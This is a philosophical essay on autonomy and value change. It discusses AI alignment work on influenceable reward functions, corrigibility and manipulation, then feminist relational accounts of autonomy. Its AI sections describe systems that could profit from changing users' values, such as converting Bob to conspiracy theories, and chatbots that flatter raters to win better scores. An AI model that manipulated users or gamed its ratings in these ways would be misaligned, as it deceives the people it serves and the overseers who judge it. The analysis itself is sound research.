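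The result then depends on what "otherwise" means. It could mean that Mara keeps the values she had eighteen months ago, that the company never advertises but the rest of her life goes on as before, or that something more respectable, such as a good sports teacher, takes the company's place. It could also refer to what she would value after thinking the matter through in ideal conditions. It can't mean "without any influence", since she would then hardly have values. The four possible baselines can lead to different verdicts. Mara's values have changed a lot in eighteen months, but if her friend would have taken her to the running club that spring anyway, they may be the same as the values she would have had without the company.

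Computer scientists have worked on this question because anyone who builds a system to satisfy people's preferences has to decide whether their past, present or future preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant had been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that would satisfy her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She would end up content, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

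### A model in which values can change

The standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a fixed function that gives the reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

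Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
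- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that the person assigns to a step when she is in cognitive state θ.

A person in one cognitive state can evaluate steps that happen while she is in another. She can therefore have a view today about how others should treat her after she has changed, and a different view about the same treatment after the change.

A person's cognitive state θ includes their values, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate a step, because the methods engineers use to learn what people want can't reliably separate these. A change in θ may therefore be a change of mood or a corrected mistake, and only some changes matter for whether the person's values are authentic.

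A policy's score under a given θ is the expected sum of Rθ over all H steps. The policy is optimal for that θ if no other policy scores higher. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. The system's designer then has to choose which θ to use to evaluate policies, since the model doesn't determine this.

The model also defines "otherwise" exactly, as what would happen under a policy of always doing nothing. The person's cognitive states would still change over time, and the paper calls the probabilities of the different paths those states might take the "natural reward evolution". Any policy that changes those probabilities influences the person. A goal creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that best achieves the goal changes those probabilities.

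This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers Mara's video feed in version B as well as the supplement company in version C. It also covers a good teacher, so it defines influence rather than manipulation.

It also compares probabilities, which limits what any one person can learn from it. Suppose 30 in 100 women like Mara would have come to prize a lean body anyway, and 60 in 100 do after seeing the advertisements. The campaign has influenced people's values. But if the advertisements turned nobody against the value, half of the women who now hold it would have held it anyway, and Mara can't work out from these figures which half she belongs to.

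### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants the system to show him the theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he always wants the system to show them to him, even if he returns to his natural state.

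The original Bob rates a step on which the system shows him conspiracy theories at −100, and the conspiracy theorist rates it at 100. We can take the value of doing nothing from another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. It is 10 a step for the person in the natural state and −100 for the person in the influenced one.

Suppose the system always influences Bob and we score each step by the values he has at that moment. The first step scores −100 because Bob still has his original values, and each later step scores 100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H if the system does nothing.

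| Whose values score the steps | Policy | H = 3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Always influence | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at each moment | Do nothing | 30 | 100 |
| The original Bob's throughout | Always influence | −300 | −1,000 |
| The original Bob's throughout | Do nothing | 30 | 100 |
| The conspiracy theorist's throughout | Always influence | 300 | 1,000 |
| The conspiracy theorist's throughout | Do nothing | −300 | −1,000 |

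Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so a system that maximises his momentary satisfaction will influence him only if it deals with him for at least three steps. The paper includes a theorem about a simpler kind of case, with two possible sets of values, no chance events and a permanent change from one set to the other. If the person's average satisfaction after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every policy that maximises momentary satisfaction over a long enough period will change her values.

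The original Bob cannot settle the comparison by giving a more extreme rating. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could rate the first step at −10,000, which would outweigh years of later enjoyment. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The bidding is possible because the total treats a point for one Bob as equal to a point for the other. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates everything 20 points higher, so doing nothing is worth 25 and being influenced is worth 20. Under both sets of values, she prefers that the system do nothing. But if each step is scored by her values at the time, doing nothing for three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises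 this total will therefore influence her, even though she never prefers it, because she gives higher ratings once influenced.

### Eight ways to decide whose values count

Scoring everything by a person's initial values avoids this and seems to remove any reason to change her, but it can also lead the system to keep her values fixed. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best policy by his initial values is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to reconvert him if he recovers. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he was about to question.

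Following a person's initial values can even change those values. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. By his initial values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would no longer want that life.

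Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, which they call objectives. They invented two of them, the constrained rule and ParetoUD.

| Objective | Whose values count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Permits bad influence, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Permits bad influence, even within a single step |
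| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Permits bad influence, by locking values in or by pushing the poet into misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would probably have had at each moment if the system did nothing | Permits any bad influence that those values favour |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but only under policies that leave the natural path of her values unchanged | Blocks all influence on her values, good or bad |
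| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Permits bad influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Permits bad influence if the designer picks badly, and sometimes even if not |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Blocks nearly all influence when those sets disagree |

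Some of these resemble methods already in use. Developers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who have just read the answers, which is close to using final values. An answer that flatters readers or hides its weaknesses can then get a better rating by changing the people who judge it. In Bob's case, this can happen in a single step. He rates the step at 10 if the system leaves him alone, but if it converts him, he looks back and rates the conversion at 100.

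Designing a system to optimize only for short-term results doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust only later, so a system that optimizes one step ahead will recommend it, while one that optimizes further ahead may not. It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. For example, a recommender might pick each video by predicting how long the whole session will last. Carroll and colleagues argue that if its engineers keep retraining it on the results, it should, in ideal conditions, come to behave as if it had planned the session from the start.

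ParetoUD is the most interesting of the eight for a theory of autonomy, because it is meant to avoid the need to decide which version of a person is the real one. It permits a policy only if no reachable version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects those that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. The paper's example is Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor into either career.

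Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, which makes it trivial. This is slightly overstated, because in Taylor's case doing nothing passes the first part and fails the second. Following the rule will still usually mean doing nothing, because any version of a person can veto an action by objecting to it. The number of vetoes also depends on what the system can do. If engineers gave a reading tutor the power to turn children into fanatics, fanatical versions of the children would become reachable, and their objections would count against an ordinary spelling lesson even if the tutor never used the power.

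Another problem with the rule is that it lets the system make Taylor a contented cook or a contented teacher by any means. If the system steers Taylor toward one of these by playing on a fear of being poor, all three versions of Taylor may still prefer the result to being stuck. People can agree that an influence improved their lives and still wonder whether the values it left them with are their own.

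The examples show that each rule permits bad influence or forbids nearly everything in at least one case. They don't show how often such cases arise, or that a ninth rule couldn't do better. The labels "desirable" and "undesirable" are the researchers' own judgements, which they invite readers to dispute. But their result is stronger because they assume that the system knows every set of values a person could have and how each would arise. No real system knows this, and even if one did, the problem of choosing between the rules would remain.

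### The same numbers with a kinder story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After exercising, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and won't want it.

Diana's case has the same structure as Bob's. Each has two cognitive states and two actions, the nudge changes Diana as the conspiracy theories changed Bob, and the rewards are the same. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. But a rule based only on the states, probabilities and rewards has to recommend the same action in both cases, so if the right actions differ, no such rule can be right in general.

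One could object that the trainer shouldn't nudge Diana. She has said she doesn't want it, and overriding her because she will be grateful later is paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues take this objection seriously and mark the verdict on Diana as uncertain. But dropping her example doesn't save the rule, because other examples fit the same numbers. A boy who hates reading may be glad for the rest of his life that a teacher kept putting books in front of him, and few people would say she should have left him alone.

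A better reply is that the model omits whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's, and that the two cases would no longer be identical if it were included. This seems right. The conspiracy theories are presumably false, so the later Bob is mistaken about the world, whereas the later Diana is correct that exercise makes her feel better. How each was influenced may matter too. But these are the facts that definitions of manipulation tried to capture, so including them raises the same disputes. Comparing values before and after, or with and without the system, can't replace a view about which influences are bad.

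Mara's friend and the supplement company could start with the same woman and produce the same change at the same speed, with the same satisfaction at every step. The model would then describe the two influences identically.

### What she would value if the system did nothing

Max Harms, who writes on AI safety, wanted an AI system that wouldn't manipulate the people overseeing it. In 2024 he admitted that he couldn't formally separate manipulation from good advice. As a stopgap he suggested penalising both, by comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He accepted that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy.

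Byrnes objected that plain factual information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he was concerned with what people want for its own sake, not with their plans. If a system tells a man that the shop is closed, he stops wanting to go there but still wants his dinner. This distinction settles easy cases like that one, but it is less clear how it applies to a woman who learns how farmers keep pigs and stops eating pork. She may always have cared about suffering and only changed her plans, or she may have started to care about pigs. In the second case, Harms's rule would count against whoever told her, even though the fact was true and relevant. He might accept that, since he also worries that a system could warp someone's values by telling them a well-chosen series of facts.

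Doing nothing is also hard to define for many systems. A video feed, for example, has to put some clip at the top. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, reasoning that a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change what counts as influence. If everyone's feed were full of fitness clips by default, a feed that showed Mara something else would count as influencing her.

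The comparison can also fail when someone else would have had the same effect. Suppose a rival company would have targeted Mara with much the same advertisement if the first company hadn't. She would have ended up with the same values either way, so by this test the first company didn't influence her, even though it did everything a manipulator does.

Finally, a person's values aren't better just because they developed without intervention. Without intervention, a girl growing up in a cult would be indoctrinated further, and a teacher who helped her question the cult would be the one changing the course of her values. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Such a baseline is useful for measuring how much an influence changed someone's values, but it can't show whether the change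 was for the worse.

### What she would value on reflection

An idealised baseline would avoid this problem, because the cult would no longer define the girl's starting point. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, considers whether AI safety needs such a baseline. A corrigible AI system is roughly one that helps its user and keeps the user in control. Armstrong compares such a system to the valet of an ageing billionaire who wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to see everything, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting that grandnephew's best photographs on top. It would be better for the valet to ask what the billionaire wants to judge by and bring a fair selection.

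Armstrong then describes three harder versions of the case. In the first, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery and could gently get him to admit it. In the second, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. The valet has to choose between serving the man as he is, as he was and as he imagines he was. In the third, the billionaire wants to give to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. Almost any lesson would fit his present values and would also shape his later ones.

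Forbidding the valet to lie, threaten or abuse wouldn't be enough. Armstrong points out that if a system could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be complete. He concludes that we have to judge by the outcome, comparing the person's resulting values with an idealised version of what they should have become. That requires at least a partial account of the person's true values, though a range of acceptable results might do. But anyone who had such an account could use it directly, and the idea of keeping the person in control would add little.

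One reader replied that we can look at what the system is trying to do. If a user asks what it hopes to achieve in a conversation and it answers "to get you to believe X", the user can object, and a helpful system will stop. A system that hid its aim would have to lie repeatedly, which is easier to detect than subtle influence. Another reader doubted that this is enough. An honest system with a slightly biased view of moral philosophy could answer every question truthfully and still lead its user to a wrong conclusion. If it then consulted the user, it would be consulting someone it had already changed.

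The idealised baseline raises a problem for autonomy that Armstrong doesn't discuss. If Mara's own values are those she would hold after perfect reflection, then someone who claims to know what she would conclude can correct her in the name of her true self, which is what Berlin feared. If we instead leave the result of reflection to her, we have to say which conditions are good for reflection, and Christman's test already faced that difficulty.

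### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Bob and Diana might differ in who they want to become, which neither of their reward functions records directly. Diana may want to become someone who exercises, even while she is too tired to want a nudge, whereas Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues introduced such "meta-preferences" to this debate in 2022, and Kanwal and Tran take the idea from them. Carroll and colleagues list the lack of meta-preferences as a limitation of their own model, which can represent a wish about influence only indirectly, through ratings of the system's actions. They suggest letting people evaluate the change from one reward function to another, which they think might better capture personal autonomy.

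This repair lets the person decide which changes are acceptable, so nobody else has to supply a theory of good values. It can also be applied in advance. In Christman's test, a person judges the history of a value she already holds, and the influence may have shaped her judgment. A meta-preference can predate the change. The smoker who hires a hypnotist has such a meta-preference, which explains why the treatment doesn't violate his autonomy.

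It gives plausible results for Mara too. Eighteen months ago she would probably have said that she didn't mind her friends drawing her into their hobbies but objected to a company choosing the days when she felt worst about herself.

But meta-preferences can change too. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will probably approve of having become one. If we count his present meta-preferences, the system can change those first and then change his other preferences with his approval. Counting only his original ones would lock him in again, this time to his old meta-preferences. A man raised in a cult may want above all that nobody weaken his faith, and a rule that always respected this wish would protect the cult from everyone who might help him. Frankfurt faced the same regress, and adding a higher level of preferences doesn't end it here either.

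A more practical problem is that most people have few settled views about how they want to change. Armstrong's billionaire has never thought about how someone should teach him about charities. Mara may never have considered what a video feed might do to her, so in version B there may be no earlier preference to respect or violate. We could guess what she would have said if someone had asked her, but her answer might have depended on how they described the feed.

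### Conditions on the path of change

Instead of choosing one moment in a person's life as the authority, Kanwal and Tran propose limits on the whole path. In their model, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it has to meet five conditions while doing so:

1. Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict with one another too much over time.
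2. At the end of the period, she should not look back and wish that the system had taken some readily available alternative.
3. Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not, on average, increase.
5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

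The fourth condition separates Bob from Diana because conspiracy theories increase his errors, while the trainer doesn't increase hers. The condition covers only factual mistakes, not moral disagreement, so it doesn't require anyone to say what Diana ought to value. It does need a standard of evidence, which people who accept a conspiracy theory will dispute. It also does little against a valet who arranges genuine photographs, unless he leaves the billionaire with a mistaken belief about the nephews.

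The second condition shares a fault with the final-values rule, because a thoroughly converted Bob will look back with approval. Kanwal and Tran need the third condition to prevent this. It limits the distance between a person's average preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline, both at each step and summed over all steps.

That formula has two odd consequences. First, because it compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could register as having no influence, even though she is certain to end up at one of them. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the full range of probabilities. Second, because the formula adds up the distance at every step, a single lasting change keeps adding to the total. If a pupil comes to love mathematics in her first month, each later month that she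 still loves it counts as much as the first, so over a long enough period even a good teacher would exceed any fixed limit.

A different baseline would reduce the second problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education we might compare the system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. This is sensible, but they add that the right baseline depends on the cultural and developmental context. A definition of legitimate influence based on it would therefore depend on what people in a society already accept from tutors, parents and friends. If a society regards an hour of religious instruction a day as ordinary schooling, an AI tutor that provided it would be close to the baseline there and far from it elsewhere.

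Kanwal and Tran present the five conditions as one reasonable set among several, and they leave open the size of the limits, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. They also report no experiment that applies the conditions to real people. Their model makes clear which decisions someone has to make, and several of these are moral.

If the baseline is the same for both, the five conditions give the same result for Mara's friend and the supplement company, provided that everything the company told her was true and she changed as quickly and as happily as she did with her friend. To condemn only the company, we could count friendship as part of the life she would otherwise have had and targeted advertising as an intrusion into it. Most of us would be willing to do that, but our reason would be what friends and companies may expect of her, not how far her values moved.

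## Relational accounts based on skills, self-trust and answerability

What Mara may expect of friends and companies depends on her relationship to them, and relational accounts of autonomy make such relationships central. Feminist philosophers have developed most of these accounts since the 1980s, although many feminists were at first suspicious of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they associated it with the self-made man, who depends on nobody and reasons as if he had no family, class or emotions. If women often value close relationships, and autonomy requires giving those up, few women will count as autonomous, and the rest will miss the social and political advantages of being considered autonomous.

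Feminists revised the concept of autonomy because they still needed it. In *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, Veltman and Piper (2014) observe that resisting oppression partly means living by one's own standards. Without some notion of autonomy, it is hard to explain what is wrong with bringing up a girl to want only what suits her brothers. Autonomy also does not require self-sufficiency. Jennifer Nedelsky argued that relationships with parents, teachers and friends make people autonomous, rather than isolation.

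However, if a relational definition implies that oppressed people lack autonomy, an essay in The Philosopher warns that we are likely to conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them. *Answerability*, a chapter on Andrea Westlund's work, calls this problem the "agency dilemma". Oppressive circumstances seem to undermine autonomy, but telling women that their circumstances deprive them of it seems to disrespect what they value. One response is to hold that bad relationships undermine autonomy only by damaging a person's abilities or her attitudes to herself, so an oppressed woman who has kept these is still autonomous.

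### Skills learned with other people

Diana Meyers defines autonomy as the use of a set of skills she calls autonomy competency. These are skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, which roughly mean finding out what one feels and wants, deciding what sort of person to be, and living accordingly. A person's authentic self is the changing set of traits that emerges as they use these skills. Her account therefore doesn't depend on identifying a self that existed before anyone influenced it, so it avoids much of the difficulty that childhood poses for Christman's account.

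People learn these skills from one another, and a bad upbringing can leave some of them undeveloped. Meyers thinks that girls in Western cultures learn to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which helps with self-discovery but hinders self-definition and self-direction. Boys tend to have the opposite problem. Sometimes the damage affects only large questions. A girl whose family treats marriage as her only serious future may handle everyday decisions very well but never ask herself whether to marry. Meyers would say she has episodic autonomy but lacks programmatic autonomy, which concerns major life decisions.

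Other people can also strengthen the skills later on. Meyers doesn't assume that every woman who goes along with female genital cutting lacks autonomy, since some conclude that tradition, marriage or having children matters more to them than bodily integrity. But she recommends education programmes that exercise introspection and imagination. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to empathise with women who had become infected and with the families of those who had died, and a third to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. The organisers presumably hoped that women would reject the practice, but a woman may still leave such a programme better able to think about it, including whether the organisers are right.

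Marilyn Friedman relies on reflection in general more than on particular skills. In her account, people are autonomous when they act on wants they have endorsed on reflection. This reflection can be unconscious and can involve emotions, so a bride's dread of her wedding may be a way of attending to what she cares about. Families and communities support autonomy by providing role models and confidence. Friedman allows that a woman may autonomously stay with an abusive husband if her religious view of marriage is what she most deeply cares about, though coercion makes it less likely that her choice reflects her deepest concerns.

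Friedman also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A woman who embraces a subservient role can pass the threshold for autonomy, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This ranking needs a defence, because the two women may have reflected equally well, and Friedman doesn't want autonomy to depend on what people value. She could say that the subservient woman will have fewer chances to act on her later reflections. That is a sensible point about her future autonomy, but it doesn't show whether her present values are her own.

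Neither account deals easily with Benson's student, whose upbringing taught her to judge herself by her looks. She may often use introspection and imagination, but mostly to picture herself thinner. Meyers concedes that even a smoothly functioning self may need a "drastic overhaul", but her account gives no reason to say this of the student unless one of the student's skills is damaged. Meyers could reply that the student lacks self-respect, which Meyers considers necessary for using the skills well. That may be true, but it brings a value into the definition, so some philosophers doubt that her account is neutral.

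### Self-trust and self-worth

Skills of reflection are of little use to someone who doesn't trust her own conclusions. Trudy Govier argues that autonomy requires relying on one's own judgement, and that nobody can do this without a sense of her own competence and worth that can survive criticism. Her examples are victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves after the assaults and lose confidence in their judgement. On her account, other people can build up or destroy the self-trust that a woman needs for autonomy, but their support is a cause of that trust and not part of autonomy itself.

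Carolyn McLeod describes a less violent way of losing self-trust. Anna is in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks, and people tell her that it could have been worse or was a blessing in disguise. Because nobody treats her grief as appropriate, she comes to feel incompetent even to describe her feelings. McLeod adds that self-trust has to be justified, since people can trust themselves too much as well as too little. A novice who is certain he can beat the stock market trusts himself completely, but this does little to make him better at running his life. The requirement is sensible, but it makes autonomy depend on how competent a person is, and other people may misjudge that.

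In a case that Paul Benson published in 1994, a physician wrongly concludes that his wife is mentally unstable because she is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. She trusts him, and the medical science of the day supports his view, so she comes to believe it too. She becomes helpless and disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth.

Unlike the husband in *Gaslight*, this husband isn't trying to deceive his wife. She can still reason, and she doesn't resist the change in how she sees herself, because she accepts it for reasons that she and the experts consider good, so she seems to pass Christman's 1991 test. Benson thinks she still lacks autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as worthy to act. To have this sense of worth, a person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of the demands she thinks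 others might properly make of her. Other people can destroy this attitude, but its definition also refers to them, so Benson's account is constitutively relational.

Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, defends tests like Christman's against this case. If the wife learned that the diagnosis was false, she would presumably object to how she came to distrust herself. But this can't be the whole answer, because a man who takes an umbrella after a mistaken weather forecast would also have acted differently had he known the truth, and nobody thinks he has lost any freedom. Allen argues that the forecast leaves the man as able to deliberate as before, whereas the diagnosis makes the wife unwilling to examine herself. It disables what he calls primary self-esteem, the ability to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct. If he is right, she has lost the use of her skills after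 all, and we can explain her case without making other people part of the definition of autonomy.

Allen extends the point to flattery. A supervisor gets an insecure worker to do a menial task by regularly telling her that nobody else in the department can do it right. She may come to depend on the praise until she can no longer examine herself honestly. Constantly pointing out someone's real faults and suggesting that she can never correct them can do similar damage. This is a useful addition to the definitions of manipulation because it identifies a harmful influence by its effect on an ability, whether or not the influencer says anything false. But it covers only influences that do a good deal of damage, so it misses a salesman who picks his moment well but leaves his customer's self-esteem intact.

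Allen also denies that a free person must feel able to answer to others. He imagines Friedrich, who comes to believe that he is a hopeless misfit and decides to become a hermit. Friedrich can't explain this to anyone, but he can still judge his conduct by his own ideals, and he had always meant to withdraw if the people around him became intolerable. Allen considers him free. This seems right insofar as Friedrich is following his long-standing plan. But he also considers himself unworthy of any company, and if he thinks so because his family told him so every day, his case begins to resemble that of the physician's wife.

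A more serious problem for these accounts is that a person may get her sense of worth from the very norms that oppress her. Hill's Deferential Wife is proud of serving her family well. Benson's student may consider herself competent to answer for her appearance because she thinks the fashion industry's standards are the ones that apply. Ruling out this kind of self-worth would probably require appealing to a contested value. Benson wants to avoid this and leaves room for views of self-worth that are not liberal or egalitarian, so he has to accept that some women in these situations are autonomous.

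### Readiness to answer

Benson's condition concerns whether a person thinks she could answer for herself, while other philosophers ask whether she is ready to do so. In *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, Keller (1997) used the skills Meyers describes to develop a model of autonomy based on dialogue. She was defending care ethics, which bases morality on caring relationships, against the criticism that it had no account of autonomy. Westlund makes readiness for dialogue part of the definition of autonomy. On her account, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside critical perspectives for the commitments that guide her actions.

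Westlund illustrates the condition with two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to consider other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if none convinces her. Westlund considers only her autonomous, although both women may live in the same way and believe the same things.

Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, asks the woman for a certain humility, an openness to the possibility that some of her commitments will turn out to be indefensible. She doesn't have to justify herself to every stranger who asks or win the argument, and her critics can be people she imagines.

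Westlund intends the condition to be neutral about values. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, supports her general approach but doubts that the condition is neutral. Holding oneself answerable means applying an expectation to oneself, and people disagree about when they owe anyone an answer. A monk who has vowed obedience might think it proud to defend himself at all. The condition also requires some view of which challenges are legitimate, and a person is unlikely to meet it if she considers herself incompetent or unworthy to answer.

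In reply, Westlund distinguishes being answerable from believing in answerability. She doesn't require the monk to approve of her definition of autonomy, just as philosophers who define autonomy by reflective endorsement don't require everyone to endorse theirs. He meets her condition if he would take seriously an argument against vows of obedience. She adds that people can argue about which challenges are legitimate, as they can about anything else. She concedes that there may be no sharp line between neutral accounts and weakly substantive ones such as Benson's, but this does little damage to her account because the value involved is so thin.

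Westlund's condition explains the Deferential Wife better than the endorsement test did. She calls deference "deep" when a woman treats every challenge to her conduct as a question for the person she defers to. Such a woman may be able to construct an argument, but she doesn't expect herself to have an answer of her own. Natalie Stoljar, in the same symposium as Benson, recounts a related case in which a woman adopts an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. The regime may organise her life for years, but Westlund thinks we would still naturally respond, "That's the depression speaking, not you!"

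However, readiness to answer may not be what makes a value a person's own. Christman, also writing in the symposium, argues that it belongs to competence rather than authenticity. If a woman responds to every criticism and still ends up with the values she started with, they were hers all along. Stoljar notes that the two fundamentalist women seem equally committed to their religion and that each regards it as essential to who she is. Westlund largely accepts this. She insists that holding oneself answerable is more than an ability to sort through reasons, but she now thinks that autonomy and authenticity do not always go together. Anyone who adopts her account and also wants values to be free of manipulation will therefore need a further condition.

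### Confident answers for absorbed norms

A person can be ready to answer for her choices and still do so entirely in terms she learned in an oppressive setting. If someone asks Benson's student why she spends so much on her hair, she can say that people judge each other by their looks and that she would be foolish to ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who have embraced an oppressive norm will often have the confidence to defend it.

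James Rocha presses this objection in the 2011 symposium. He argues that, on Westlund's account, a woman living under the Taliban is autonomous if she has internalised its values and can defend them against anyone. He says the same of the comedian Dave Chappelle's character Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist who doesn't know that he is black. Rocha finds it strange to call people autonomous when an outside process has turned their values against their self-respect. He would call them non-autonomous but say that we owe them respect because they are capable of autonomy. This respect would still rule out coercing or brainwashing them.

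Westlund answers that Bigsby fails her test because he can't entertain the possibility that he is wrong. Having a reply to every objection is different from being open to objections. Westlund thinks a person who is open to objections has "domesticated" the processes that shaped her, since she can review the commitments they produced. Westlund also believes that most cultures are complex enough to contain some ideas a critic can use. For example, a woman who learned from scripture that wives should obey may know other passages that describe men and women as equal before God.

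This approach seems better than a single verdict on all religious women. In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Herr considers the Women's Mosque Movement in Egypt, whose participants defend nonliberal religious values and work hard to live by them. On Westlund's account, nobody could tell from these women's beliefs alone whether they are autonomous. One would have to find out how each responds to a serious challenge.

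Stoljar doubts that such challenges will always come. A woman in an oppressive setting may never meet anyone who questions her values, so she will never use her readiness to respond. Girls who grow up without schooling or open debate may not develop that readiness at all. Westlund accepts that some answerable people are never challenged, but she maintains that they still differ from people who are not answerable. Most of us hold some values that nobody has ever questioned, and it would be harsh to say that we do not hold them autonomously. But until somebody challenges a woman, others will find it hard to know whether she would listen, and she may not know either. *Answerability* concludes that readiness to answer may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

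Benson defends a more generous view in his chapter of Veltman and Piper's book. He thinks that taking women's experience seriously includes respecting them as people who can answer for what they do, even if their upbringing gave them harmful attitudes. Women who criticise traditional femininity often accepted it at first, and he wants to be able to say that they came to criticise it autonomously, from within. He also denies that a theory of autonomy has to explain everything that is wrong with oppression. This is probably the best response to the objection, but it implies that the student may be autonomous even if the fashion industry manipulated her.

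### When the critics use the same feeds

Westlund's footholds help only if some people see things differently. Suppose that Mara, in version B, asks her three closest friends whether she has become too concerned with her body, and they all tell her that it suits her. They have watched the same sort of clips for as long as she has, so the same software may have helped to form all three opinions. Relying on their agreement would then be like Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. Imagining critics is not much safer, because she will base them on people she has heard.

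Mara can still meet Westlund's condition, which requires only that she be open to criticism, but her openness now protects her less. The accounts based on skills and self-trust face the same difficulty. The friends who help her discover what she wants may point her toward things the feed brought to their attention, and her confidence may depend on praise from people who learned what to praise from the feed.

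People in an isolated village also shared their influences, but they usually knew which opinions came from the pulpit and could recognise an outsider. A feed's influence is harder to notice because it reaches Mara through several people who seem to have formed their views separately. But a feed can also introduce her to critics whom no villager would have met, and because it ranks clips for each user, her friends may be seeing quite different things. A common influence doesn't always produce agreement either. Sisters raised in the same church may argue about it all their lives. How far shared feeds weaken criticism is an empirical question that the experiments on X's feeds don't answer, because they didn't examine how well users' friends could challenge them.

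We could require that at least some of a person's critics not share the influence that gave her the value. For Mara, one such critic might be an aunt who has never used the app. This is good practical advice, but no critic is independent of everything that shaped Mara. Even her aunt shares her language, her country and probably many of her assumptions about health. A definition would therefore have to specify which shared influences disqualify a critic, and to do that we would already have to know which influences are suspect.

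### Whether a chat assistant can be a partner in answerability

Mara could put her question to a chat assistant instead of her friends, but *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that it would offer a real outside perspective. The paper treats the self as something that people keep forming through their relations with others and with technology. A human assistant has her own position in the world, with her own surroundings and concerns, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's position. Language models tend to mirror and flatter their users, and a company can also train them to keep people engaged. Such a system might reinforce Mara's existing preferences, or it might keep adapting to her changes and exploit them.

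Users of companion chatbots value them partly because they are always available and don't judge. Some report feeling safer discussing sexual fantasies with a chatbot than with a person, and Schiller and colleagues grant that some people can explore something of themselves this way. But they argue that being seen from outside by another human being, even with some shame, is part of how we come to understand ourselves. On this view, chatbots are poor critics because they don't judge their users.

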